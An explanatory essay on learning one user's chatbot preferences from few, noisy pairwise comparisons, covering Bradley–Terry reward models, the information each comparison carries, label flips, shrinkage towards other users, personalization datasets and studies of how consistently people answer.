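# Learning one person's preferences from sparse, noisy feedback

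## What is being learned, and from what data

Companies that build chatbots tune them with human judgements. People compare answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they tend to choose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Normally, companies pool everyone's judgements to train a single model. Personalized preference learning instead uses one person's own judgements to learn what that person likes and answer them accordingly.

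Suppose a user, Ruth, has compared ten pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and judged the shorter response better eight times. She may like brevity, but the shorter responses may also have been the plainer ones, or the ones without bullet points. She may want quick answers about cooking, the subject of all ten prompts, but not about her tax return. The two exceptions may be mistakes, or they may be the two prompts on which she wanted detail. The ten comparisons are compatible with all of these explanations, which lead to different predictions about the eleventh.

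### From choices to rewards

The standard tool for such predictions is a reward model, which gives a response a score meant to predict how much people, or one person, will like it. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, added such a layer to a model that already wrote summaries.

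Ruth never gave any numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B, given prompt x, is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's reward:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that Ruth picks A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% because only the gap matters, so rewards can't be compared between two users as amounts of satisfaction.

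Fitting runs the formula backwards. Maximum likelihood picks the reward model under which the recorded choices were most probable, and this amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

where y⁺ is the response the user chose and y⁻ the one she rejected. In the example above, the comparison adds 0.37 to the loss if Ruth picks A and 1.17 if she picks B, so a confident wrong prediction costs much more than a confident right one.

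Suppose the reward model for Ruth has one adjustable number, w, the bonus a response gets for being the shorter of the two. She chose the shorter response eight times out of ten, so the loss is lowest at w = log 4, or about 1.39, where the predicted chance of her choosing it is exactly 80%. If she had picked the shorter response all ten times, no finite w would be best, because the loss would keep falling as w grew and the predicted chance approached 100%. Fitting procedures therefore usually add a penalty on large values of w.

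Researchers mostly judge a fitted reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of the user's comparisons left out of fitting for which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. A system can use the reward model to pick the best of several drafts or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same logistic loss, so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In place of the reward, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the new model and its probability under the original model, multiplied by a constant that controls how far the new model may move from the original.

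### Where knowledge of a user can sit

A reward that differs between people has to depend on information about the person asking. That information can be stored as text in the prompt, in a small vector that conditions the model, or in the model's weights.

The simplest way to represent a user's preferences is as text. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions in *PRISM-X*: a description of the user with details such as age, gender and employment, and a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the user's survey answers, past conversations and ratings. The system can also include a few of the user's old comparisons as examples. Text needs no training, and Ruth could read and correct it. But the model has to process it again for every reply, which in that experiment took 38 times as many tokens as fine-tuning, and the text contains only what a person or model managed to put into words.

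A vector can represent tastes that nobody has put into words. In the same work, each user gets a short list of weights on a bank of shared components. These weights are per-user parameters, numbers fitted only to that user's data. The weighted mixture goes in front of the prompt as ten artificial tokens that don't correspond to words, and training adjusts the weights, the components and the language model together. Other methods use a second network to compute the vector from the user's answers, so a new user needs no fitting. With either approach, Ruth can no longer read the system's model of her preferences.

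Finally, the model's own weights can change. One method that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *When Personalization Meets Reality* trains a separate reward model for each user, built on a language model with seven billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and learns an adapter, which is a set of small corrections to several weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) reject even this for a large user base, because nobody can gather enough data for every user or store an adapter for each. The lack of data seems the stronger objection, since storage is getting cheaper but Ruth has still given only ten comparisons.

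### Why the data are hard to use

The most obvious problem is a shortage of labels, but more labels would not solve everything, because people are also inconsistent. Shown the same two responses next week, Ruth might pick the other one, especially if they were close. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded answer is the opposite of the user's settled preference. It is not small. Dong and colleagues, arguing from the reliability of survey answers, think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistency by giving the less-liked response some chance of being chosen, which is 31% in the example above.

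It does not account for preferences changing over time. If Ruth changes jobs and starts to want long, technical responses, her old comparisons become misleading, however carefully she made them. This is called preference drift. In a short record it looks just like inconsistency, because both appear as two answers that contradict each other. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their hired labelers' criteria might shift with practice, so they kept inserting the same type of comparison into new batches and found that the labelers' choices stayed roughly constant.

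*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) separates seen users, whose comparisons were used in training, from unseen users, who contributed none and supply only a few comparisons afterwards. Fitting a model to those few comparisons is called few-shot adaptation, and each comparison is a shot. Products get new users every day, so the separation matters when reading results. A model may predict seen users' new choices well and still be useless for a new user.

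A shared reward model, fit to everybody's comparisons instead of Ruth's alone, averages out noise and can make predictions for new users, but it also averages out disagreement. Suppose half of all users always want the shorter response and half always want the longer one. The w that best fits the pooled data is zero, so the model predicts 50% for everyone, even though each user is perfectly predictable. If 70% of users want the shorter response and 30% the longer one, the model predicts 70% for the shorter response each time, so it favors the wrong response for everyone in the minority. This happens because the Bradley–Terry model allows only for random error around one set of rewards. When some users have a different set of rewards, the model treats the difference as more random error.

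*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows this failure with two simulated users, one who cares only about helpfulness and one who cares only about honesty. A shared reward model reached 50% held-out accuracy, and a model that first inferred the user's type from a few answers reached 75%. The 50% was nearly guaranteed, because the pairs on which the two users agree had been removed. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 60 simulated users, who had opposite preferences on 37% of the response pairs. A single set of reward weights predicted 52% of held-out choices, and weights fitted to each user predicted 91%. When the same procedure was applied to data from real people, per-user weights gave no reliable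 gain.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also shows how well general taste predicts one user's preferences. Each item pairs a response that meets a user's particular requirements with one that avoids them, and the reward models see nothing about the user. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, peaked at 75.94% accuracy. This is well above chance, partly because what one user wants overlaps with what most users want. Small differences in general quality may also have helped, since human raters scored the rejected responses at 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 and the chosen ones at 4.9 or more.

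### Six datasets

The case for personalization depends on how much people disagree, which depends on whose choices are in the data. Six datasets recur in this research. Three contain choices made by real people, and three contain choices made by simulated users, which are programs that give preference labels in place of a person.

| Dataset | Users | Judgements per user | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
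| PRISM | 1,500 people | median 19 | Participants rating their own chats |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | median 67 | Paid annotators in five countries |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 people with at least 50 labels each | about 4,000 on average | Hired labelers trained to a common standard |
| PersonalLLM | Any number, simulated | Any number | Weighted sums of ten reward models |
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | about 53,000 in all | GPT-4, told what to prefer |
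| UltraFeedback-P | 2 or 4, simulated | 2 to 8 shown to the model at a time | GPT-4's scores on one aspect of quality |

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant had about six conversations with language models, two on any topic, two on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the best-rated model, which gave two responses at every later turn. This produced 68,371 rated responses, which researchers convert into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. The dataset also includes a detailed profile of every participant, and 530 of them returned two years later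 for the PRISM-X experiment. One weakness for studying individual preferences is that participants wrote their own prompts, so nobody else judged the same responses and the data contain no direct examples of two people disagreeing about one pair.

Community Alignment fixes this by having at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the dataset in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The table's medians for both datasets come from that paper, where one choice from a set of responses counts as one judgement. Other papers report larger numbers for the same people because they count picking the best of four responses as three comparisons, the winner against each of the others.

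Zhang and colleagues also changed which responses people see. A comparison can only reveal a taste on which the two responses differ, so no number of comparisons will reveal Ruth's taste for a kind of response she never sees. Language models tend to produce responses with much the same outlook. When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then had a GPT-4o-based judge relabel PRISM's original responses according to one chosen value at a time. Fine-tuning on those labels barely moved a model towards the value, while fine-tuning on the more varied responses produced a model that won 70–90% of matches against the original. Because the same judge labeled both sets, the weak result with PRISM was due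 to its responses rather than to inconsistent labelers.

Reddit TL;DR has far more labels per person. It comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who paid labelers to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. The table's figures are from Bose and colleagues, who kept the 40 workers with at least 50 labels each. The labelers are real people, but Stiennon and colleagues trained them to agree with the researchers' judgements rather than express their own taste, monitored their work, and dismissed the worst performers. Even so, labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of comparisons. The other 28% must include both individual taste and error, which can't be separated with only one label per person per pair.

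The simulated users' preferences are much tidier. For PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them all with ten existing reward models. Each user has a random weight for each reward model, with the weights summing to one, and prefers the response with the highest weighted score. One setting controls how evenly the weights are spread. At one extreme each user follows a single reward model, and at the other all users have nearly the same preferences. For P-SOUPS, introduced in *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose between responses under one of six instructions. The instructions form three opposed pairs: prefer a response suited to a schoolchild or to a PhD student, a concise or an exhaustive one, and a friendly or an unfriendly one. Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P,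 the dataset used in the helpfulness-and-honesty experiment above, from *UltraFeedback*. For that earlier dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score responses to 63,967 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each simulated user in UltraFeedback-P judges responses by only one of those scores.

None of these simulated users contradicts itself in the data. A PersonalLLM user is a fixed formula, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. GPT-4 could answer a repeated question differently, but the datasets keep only one verdict per question, so no contradiction can show up. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users behave like people. Simulation provides a known right answer and as many users as an experiment needs, but it leaves out slips and changes of mind.

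The amount of disagreement is also artificial. Dong and colleagues found that at least 30% of users go against the majority on 98% of comparisons in P-SOUPS, 16% in PersonalLLM and 27% among the five busiest TL;DR workers. In P-SOUPS, a majority vote matches any given user's choices only 51–59% of the time, so a shared reward model is bound to fail. Among the TL;DR workers it matches 81–87% of the time, so a personal model can add little.

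## How much a handful of comparisons can reveal

Ruth chose the shorter response in eight of ten comparisons, and the best-fitting bonus for shortness was w = 1.39. But a user with no preference about length, choosing as if by coin flip, would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The reliability of the estimate depends on how much information each comparison carries, which can be calculated.

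### The information in one comparison

Let x be the difference between two responses on the feature that w rewards. In Ruth's case x is 1, because one response is the shorter and the other isn't. The Bradley–Terry model gives a chance p = 1/(1 + e^−wx) that she picks the shorter one. Write y = 1 if she does and y = 0 if she doesn't. The logarithm of the probability of her answer is then y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is x(y − p). If the slope tends to be steep, a small change in w makes the model fit her answers noticeably worse, so the answers pin w down tightly. The average squared slope is called the Fisher information:

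$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[x^2 (y-p)^2\right] = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

Information adds up over independent comparisons, and with enough of them the variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. When the person is nearly indifferent, p is about 1/2, so a comparison with x = 1 contributes 1/4 to the total, and the variance after n such comparisons is about 4/n.

Ruth is not near indifference. At p = 0.8, each of her comparisons carries 0.16 units of information, which makes the standard error (the square root of the variance) 0.79. Two standard errors either side of 1.39 give a range from −0.19 to 2.97, which corresponds to a 45% to 95% chance that she picks the shorter response next time.

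Weaker tastes take more comparisons to detect. A user with w = 0.5 picks the shorter response 62% of the time. Telling that weight from zero at two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.25, or a total information of 16. Each comparison carries 0.235, so about 68 are needed. With that many, the estimates for about half of such users would still fall short of the threshold, because an estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting the taste in four out of five of these users takes nearly 140 comparisons. The median participant in PRISM or Community Alignment made fewer than 68 judgements, so these datasets can barely establish one modest taste for a typical person.

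The direction of a preference is easier to learn than its strength. For the same user, the majority of ten comparisons gives the right direction 78% of the time, with ties broken by a coin flip. Predicting from that majority gives an average held-out accuracy of 57%, compared with 62% for a model with the exact value of w. Getting the direction right 95% of the time takes about 43 comparisons.

### Near-ties and obvious choices

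Now let x measure how much shorter one response is, in hundreds of words, for a user whose weight is 1 per hundred words.

| Difference in length | Chance of picking the shorter | Information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 52% | 0.0025 | about 6,400 |
| 50 words | 62% | 0.059 | 272 |
| 100 words | 73% | 0.197 | 81 |
| 240 words | 92% | 0.439 | 36 |
| 600 words | 99.8% | 0.089 | 180 |

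When the responses differ by ten words, her choice is close to a coin flip for any plausible w, so it hardly depends on her taste. When they differ by 600 words, she picks the shorter one almost every time, but she would do so at least 99% of the time with any w above 0.8. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result shows little about how good either player is. If x can vary, the best pair here is one where the model gives the shorter response a 92% chance of being picked. The common advice to ask about pairs the model rates 50–50 is right only if x is fixed. Finding the best pair requires a rough idea of w, which is a problem for the question-choosing methods covered later.

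A 50–50 record can also come from a difference that the user failed to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor β before applying the logistic function. If one of two fluent answers contains a factual error, a careful reader strongly prefers the other, while a hurried reader picks at random. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those random picks gives the two answers equal rewards. When choices are close to 50–50, the information each comparison provides about the true gap is proportional to β², so halving β quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

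Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating their choices to the true difference varied sixfold across participants, so the information per answer near indifference varied 36-fold. The task tests eyesight as well as attention, so 36 is not an estimate for chatbot users. The experiment also suggests that a chatbot could learn more by recording response times, which requires no extra questions. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), but response time carried 0.035 bits, as people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs.

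### The price of flipped answers

In the Bradley–Terry model mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Misclicks don't follow that rule. Suppose that, on top of the model's own randomness, a share e of Ruth's answers come out the wrong way round whatever the pair. The recorded answer then favors the shorter response with probability q = e + (1 − 2e)p, and the information becomes

$$I(w) = \frac{x^2 (1-2e)^2\, p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

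Near indifference, p and q are both about 1/2, and the information reduces to (1 − 2e)²x²/4. A flip rate of 0.15 leaves 0.7² = 49% of the information, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed, so the 68 comparisons for w = 0.5 become about 143. A flip rate of 0.25 quadruples the number of labels needed, and 0.4 multiplies it by 25. The loss is worse on easy pairs. At p = 0.95, a flip rate of 0.15 removes about 85% of the information, because an unexpected answer would otherwise be revealing but is now probably a slip.

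These flips account for only part of the disagreement when people answer the same question twice and contradict themselves, which the next section covers. Another part is randomness that the Bradley–Terry model already includes, so using the full disagreement rate as e would count that randomness twice.

Flips also bias the estimate. Fitting the ordinary model to a user with w = 0.5 and e = 0.15 gives about 0.35, however many labels there are. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the bias with a corrected loss:

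$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{answer as recorded}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{answer reversed})}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true answers. For a model with d parameters and n comparisons, they prove that the estimation error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The number of labels needed to reach a given error therefore grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as in the calculation above. The proof assumes that labels are flipped at random and at a known rate, that the model is linear in known features, and that the responses cover those features well. Real mistakes are probably more common on long and difficult pairs. The rate is also unknown in practice, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, which requires far more than ten comparisons.

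### Eight numbers or 4,096

In this bound, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d, the number of weights fitted to the user. A reward model usually ends with one weight for each number in the language model's last layer, which means 4,096 weights for many models with seven or eight billion parameters. If a system fitted all 4,096 to Ruth alone, instead of eight weights on features that all users share, it would need 512 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

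Her ten comparisons span at most ten directions of that 4,096-dimensional space and carry no information about the other 4,086. Barring exact coincidences among the pairs, some setting of the weights fits any pattern of ten answers perfectly, including one made by flipping coins, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the model has learned her preferences. The maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist, for the same reason as when Ruth picked the shorter response all ten times.

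*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (2018) proves that in large problems an estimate is almost certain to exist above a sharp boundary in the number of comparisons per weight, and almost certain not to exist below it. For coin-flip answers the boundary is two comparisons per weight, or 8,192 comparisons for 4,096 weights. The boundary is higher for real preferences, because predictable answers are easier to fit perfectly. Even a model with only eight weights can fit coin-flip answers perfectly 98% of the time with ten comparisons, half the time with 16, and 0.4% of the time with 30.

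A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite, but in directions where the comparisons carry no information, the estimate depends only on the penalty. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) bounds a user's error by the square root of d divided by the square root of the information in the least-covered direction. A hundred comparisons between responses that differ only in length would leave that bound useless for a model that also has a weight for tone. Good coverage is easier with a small set of features, but if those features don't capture what Ruth cares about, more comparisons won't help. LoRe and similar methods, described later, learn the features from other users.

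### Mixing one user's answers with everyone else's

Other users also provide a sensible starting guess. Suppose that w varies between users with variance τ² around a known average, and that Ruth's own estimate has a noise variance of v = 4/n. A system can mix the two, putting weight a on her own estimate and 1 − a on the average. The expected squared error is

$$a^2 v + (1-a)^2\tau^2$$

where the first term is noise from her few answers and the second is the error of treating her as average. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

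$$a = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v} = \frac{n}{n + 4/\tau^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each user's estimate towards the average. With τ² = 0.25, a is n/(n + 16):

| Comparisons | Weight on the user's own data | Error, own data only | Error, average only | Error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
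| 50 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With fewer than 16 comparisons, a system that ignores Ruth's answers does better than one that uses only her answers. A flip rate of 0.15 raises that threshold to about 33. If the average user is indifferent to length, the best mix of her answers and the average lowers the estimate of her weight from 1.39 to about 0.53, and the predicted chance that she picks the shorter response from 80% to 63%. Without the 4/n approximation, which is rough for a weight as large as hers, the predicted chance is 61%.

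The halfway point depends heavily on how much people differ. It falls to four comparisons if τ² is 1 and rises to 80 if τ² is 0.05. A handful of answers is therefore enough to tell apart simulated users with strong and opposite tastes, such as those in P-SOUPS, which helps explain why personalization looks so good with them.

The formula assumes that the average and τ² are known, that comparisons are independent with x = 1, that w is near zero and that Ruth's taste is stable. It also treats her own estimate as unbiased, although that estimate is infinite if she always picks the same way. In practice, systems therefore add a penalty of (w − average)²/(2τ²) to the loss when fitting w. The average is also a poor guess when users split into groups with opposite tastes.

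Liu and colleagues account for groups with different preferences by pooling data only between users who seem alike. A looser standard of similarity reduces noise by adding data, but it also adds bias by including people with different tastes. In their experiment on Reddit TL;DR, this method beat two standard clustering methods, especially when data were scarce. The algorithm links two users only if their estimates differ by less than a threshold minus both margins of error. After ten comparisons each, those margins would exceed any useful threshold, so the algorithm would link no one. TL;DR workers gave thousands of labels on average, so they may still have had hundreds each when data were scarce.

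### What the fitted rewards depend on

So far we have assumed that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) drops that assumption. It proves that, with unlimited data, fitting the model finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. These rewards match every probability if any set of rewards can; otherwise, they depend on which pairs the user saw.

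Fitting rewards to a user's comparisons can rank the wrong response first. In an example from Xing, a user picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted rewards rank B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Xing also found more such inconsistencies than chance would produce in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare language models. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also pool many people and prompts, so they show little about whether one person's choices fit the model.

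Pukdee and colleagues show that, with limited data, accuracy depends on margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the gap between its true rewards, and the fitted model orders the pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than that gap. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. Any two candidate reward models disagree by some amount on the training pairs and by some amount on the test responses, and the connectivity λ is the smallest ratio of the first amount to the second. All of Ruth's prompts were about cooking, so a model that rewards brevity everywhere and one that rewards it only in recipes agree on all ten comparisons. If the test includes her tax return, λ is zero because the two models disagree there.

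The accuracy guarantee holds with high probability, for any threshold k above zero:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

Here D is a constant, and Cₙ measures how flexible the model class is relative to the amount of data. Cₙ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if the connectivity halves, keeping the same guarantee takes four times as many comparisons. The theorem doesn't give a value for D, so it doesn't determine how many comparisons Ruth should make.

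It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates (an appendix relaxes this), that rewards are bounded, and that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other for each prompt. Personal data often violate the last assumption. For instance, when researchers turn a PRISM participant's ratings of four responses into pairs, the winner and the losers come from the same small set.

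Pukdee and colleagues also tested the idea on real datasets. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four sources and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained on two datasets focused largely on safety, which had low connectivity to the test data, reached 74% and 75% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes with smaller margins but the highest connectivity, reached 78%. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which combined large margins with fairly high connectivity, gave 82%. Four datasets provide only weak evidence of a trend, and the less connected of the two safety datasets gave slightly higher accuracy than the other. The test labels also came from a reward model, and the experiment did not fit any model to an individual.

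Having the user pick the best of several responses can produce larger margins. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), by the same three researchers, shows that a larger set widens margins but lowers connectivity, so it helps most when labels are few. Pairing the best of 16 responses with another chosen at random gave the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs as ordinary comparisons did with 8,192. However, a reward model picked the best response, and a person might need more comparisons to do so than the paper counts. It counts log₂ N comparisons for a set of N responses, or four for a set of 16. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, but completing those rounds takes 15 comparisons. A person would save effort only if they could spot the best response at a glance.

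### Why the other users have to differ

Learning good features from other users works only if those users have different tastes. Suppose a response's appeal depends on humor and detail, and every existing user values the two equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two, so no number of their comparisons can distinguish a funny, sketchy answer from a dry, thorough one. Their data therefore doesn't help predict the choices of a new user who loves detail and hates jokes.

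Kang (2026) formalizes this as a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and the users are diverse enough if their weights point in enough different directions that any change in the features would alter someone's rewards. With J features, this takes at least J users. Kang's exact condition is looser because it covers only changes that could alter which response is best. If it holds, the total reward that users lose to bad recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If it fails, Kang states, the worst-case loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

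The theorem assumes that rewards follow the weighted sum exactly, that the set of users is fixed and finite, and that for every user and prompt the best response beats all others by some minimum margin. The last assumption is doubtful for real data because language models often produce near-ties. Kang defends it as a modeling convention, arguing that labels on near-ties are unreliable.

The claim that diversity is necessary also looks weaker than the paper suggests. If two sets of features fit all existing users' choices equally well, they give those users the same rewards, so those users get the same recommendations either way. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets derives its guarantee from its other assumptions, without assuming diversity. A lack of diversity hurts new users, but a theorem about a fixed set of people doesn't cover them. The supporting simulations are also far from the few-shot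 case. One ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 comparisons per user.

PersonalLLM's simulated users meet the diversity condition because their weights are random. The TL;DR labelers may well not meet it, because they were trained to a common standard. Nobody can check the condition directly for PRISM or Community Alignment, because the users' true weights are unknown and noise makes the estimated weights look diverse even when everyone has the same taste. For a user with 19 judgements, the PRISM median, noise alone gives an estimated weight a variance of about 0.21 if each judgement counts as one comparison. That is nearly as much as the 0.25 assumed above for real differences between people.

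## How consistent one person's answers are

The flip rates of 0.15 and 0.25 in the previous calculations were only examples. To measure the real rate, researchers have to ask people the same question twice, and few who collect preference data have done so. Existing retests suggest that people rarely contradict themselves on easy pairs but fairly often on close ones.

### Why an answer changes

Slips such as misreading something or clicking the wrong button seem to be only a small part of why Ruth might pick one response on Monday and the other on Thursday. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When participants in the larger study were asked to confirm their choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Yet over two weeks, the same people departed from their usual answer on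 contested pairs 12–14% of the time.

A weak preference is a more likely cause. If Ruth finds two responses almost equally good, small things will decide which one she picks, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The kidney data fit this explanation. Participants answered less consistently on pairs that their own fitted weights scored similarly. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one contested pair.

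*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds two causes of inconsistency from older research on surveys and decisions. A constructed preference is a judgement that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. One PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. Another participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

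A model can still learn from a constructed preference. If Ruth would choose response A in 75% of the moods and situations in which she might see the pair, the model can treat that as a weak preference for A. If she has a non-attitude, she has no settled preference to learn, and her answer is effectively a coin flip. We can't tell the two apart from a single answer, and even repeated answers may not be enough, because a very unstable constructed preference produces the same pattern as no preference.

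### Noise averages out, bias does not

The way a system presents the responses can also change the answer. Suppose Ruth leans towards whichever response is on the left. Let s be 1 if response A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let b be the strength of the lean:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + b s)}}$$

With b = 0.5, she picks the left one of two equally good responses 62% of the time. If the system places responses at random, as Kirk and colleagues did with the models in PRISM-X, her lean to the left favors each kind of response equally often. The system also knows s, so it can estimate b and remove the effect. But if the shorter response is always on the left, her choices depend only on the sum of b and w, her bonus for shortness. Even a thousand comparisons would then give a very precise estimate of b + w but no separate estimate of w.

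Rewording a request can move individual ratings in both directions, or it can shift the average. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that make the same request in different words. On two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences went both ways, so the averages were 48 and 49. On two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of annotators gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Recruiting more annotators would not close that 15-point gap between the averages. However, a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference.

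Length is harder to classify, because a reaction to length can be a bias or a taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM and found that length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities participants said they valued. But participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings. A system that removed the effect of length for everyone would lose part of what it needs to learn about Ruth.

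### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether an answer reflects a real preference. A person should answer an item similarly when it is repeated at a different time, when it is reworded, and when its responses appear in a different order, and should take consistent positions on related items. For the check over time, a person's score is the share of repeated items they give the same answer to, or an answer within 15 points on a 100-point scale. These checks don't detect someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive". That is a problem for pooled data but hardly for a model of that person, who will presumably keep wanting supportive answers.

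They looked in PRISM for pairs of similar prompts by the same participant and compared the scores given to the responses, counting a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. The median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs.

Similar prompts are not repeats, though, if the responses differ. Of the 136 conflicting pairs in the main analysis, 65 had the same response, and 44 also had the same model. In the other 71, the participant scored two different responses and may have liked one better. Chen and colleagues found a median gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest scores within a single PRISM conversation.

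Differences between responses probably affect the 56.4% even more. The main analysis covers 683 pairs, of which 20% conflict. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs, of which 55% conflict, and the 56.4%, which is the median participant's figure, seems much more likely to come from this larger set. PRISM could hardly contain that many separate repeats. But Chen and colleagues count 29,347 responses to 7,978 opening prompts, and pairing the responses to each prompt gives a little over 40,000 pairs. If the larger set consists mainly of these pairs, the 56.4% mostly measures how often people give different scores to different responses, as they were asked to do in PRISM.

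The 44 exact repeats are better evidence that inconsistency exists. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the 44 cases can't show how often people's scores flip. Some repeats may come from a single occasion. In one prompt, the person thanks the model for its advice, which they are unlikely to have typed twice in the same words. After the first turn, PRISM showed two samples from the same model together, and these could have been identical.

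The researchers used PluriHarms again to test whether inconsistent annotators distort group judgements. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores. When they split the annotators at the median of this ratio, the more consistent half gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. The paper describes this difference as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount.

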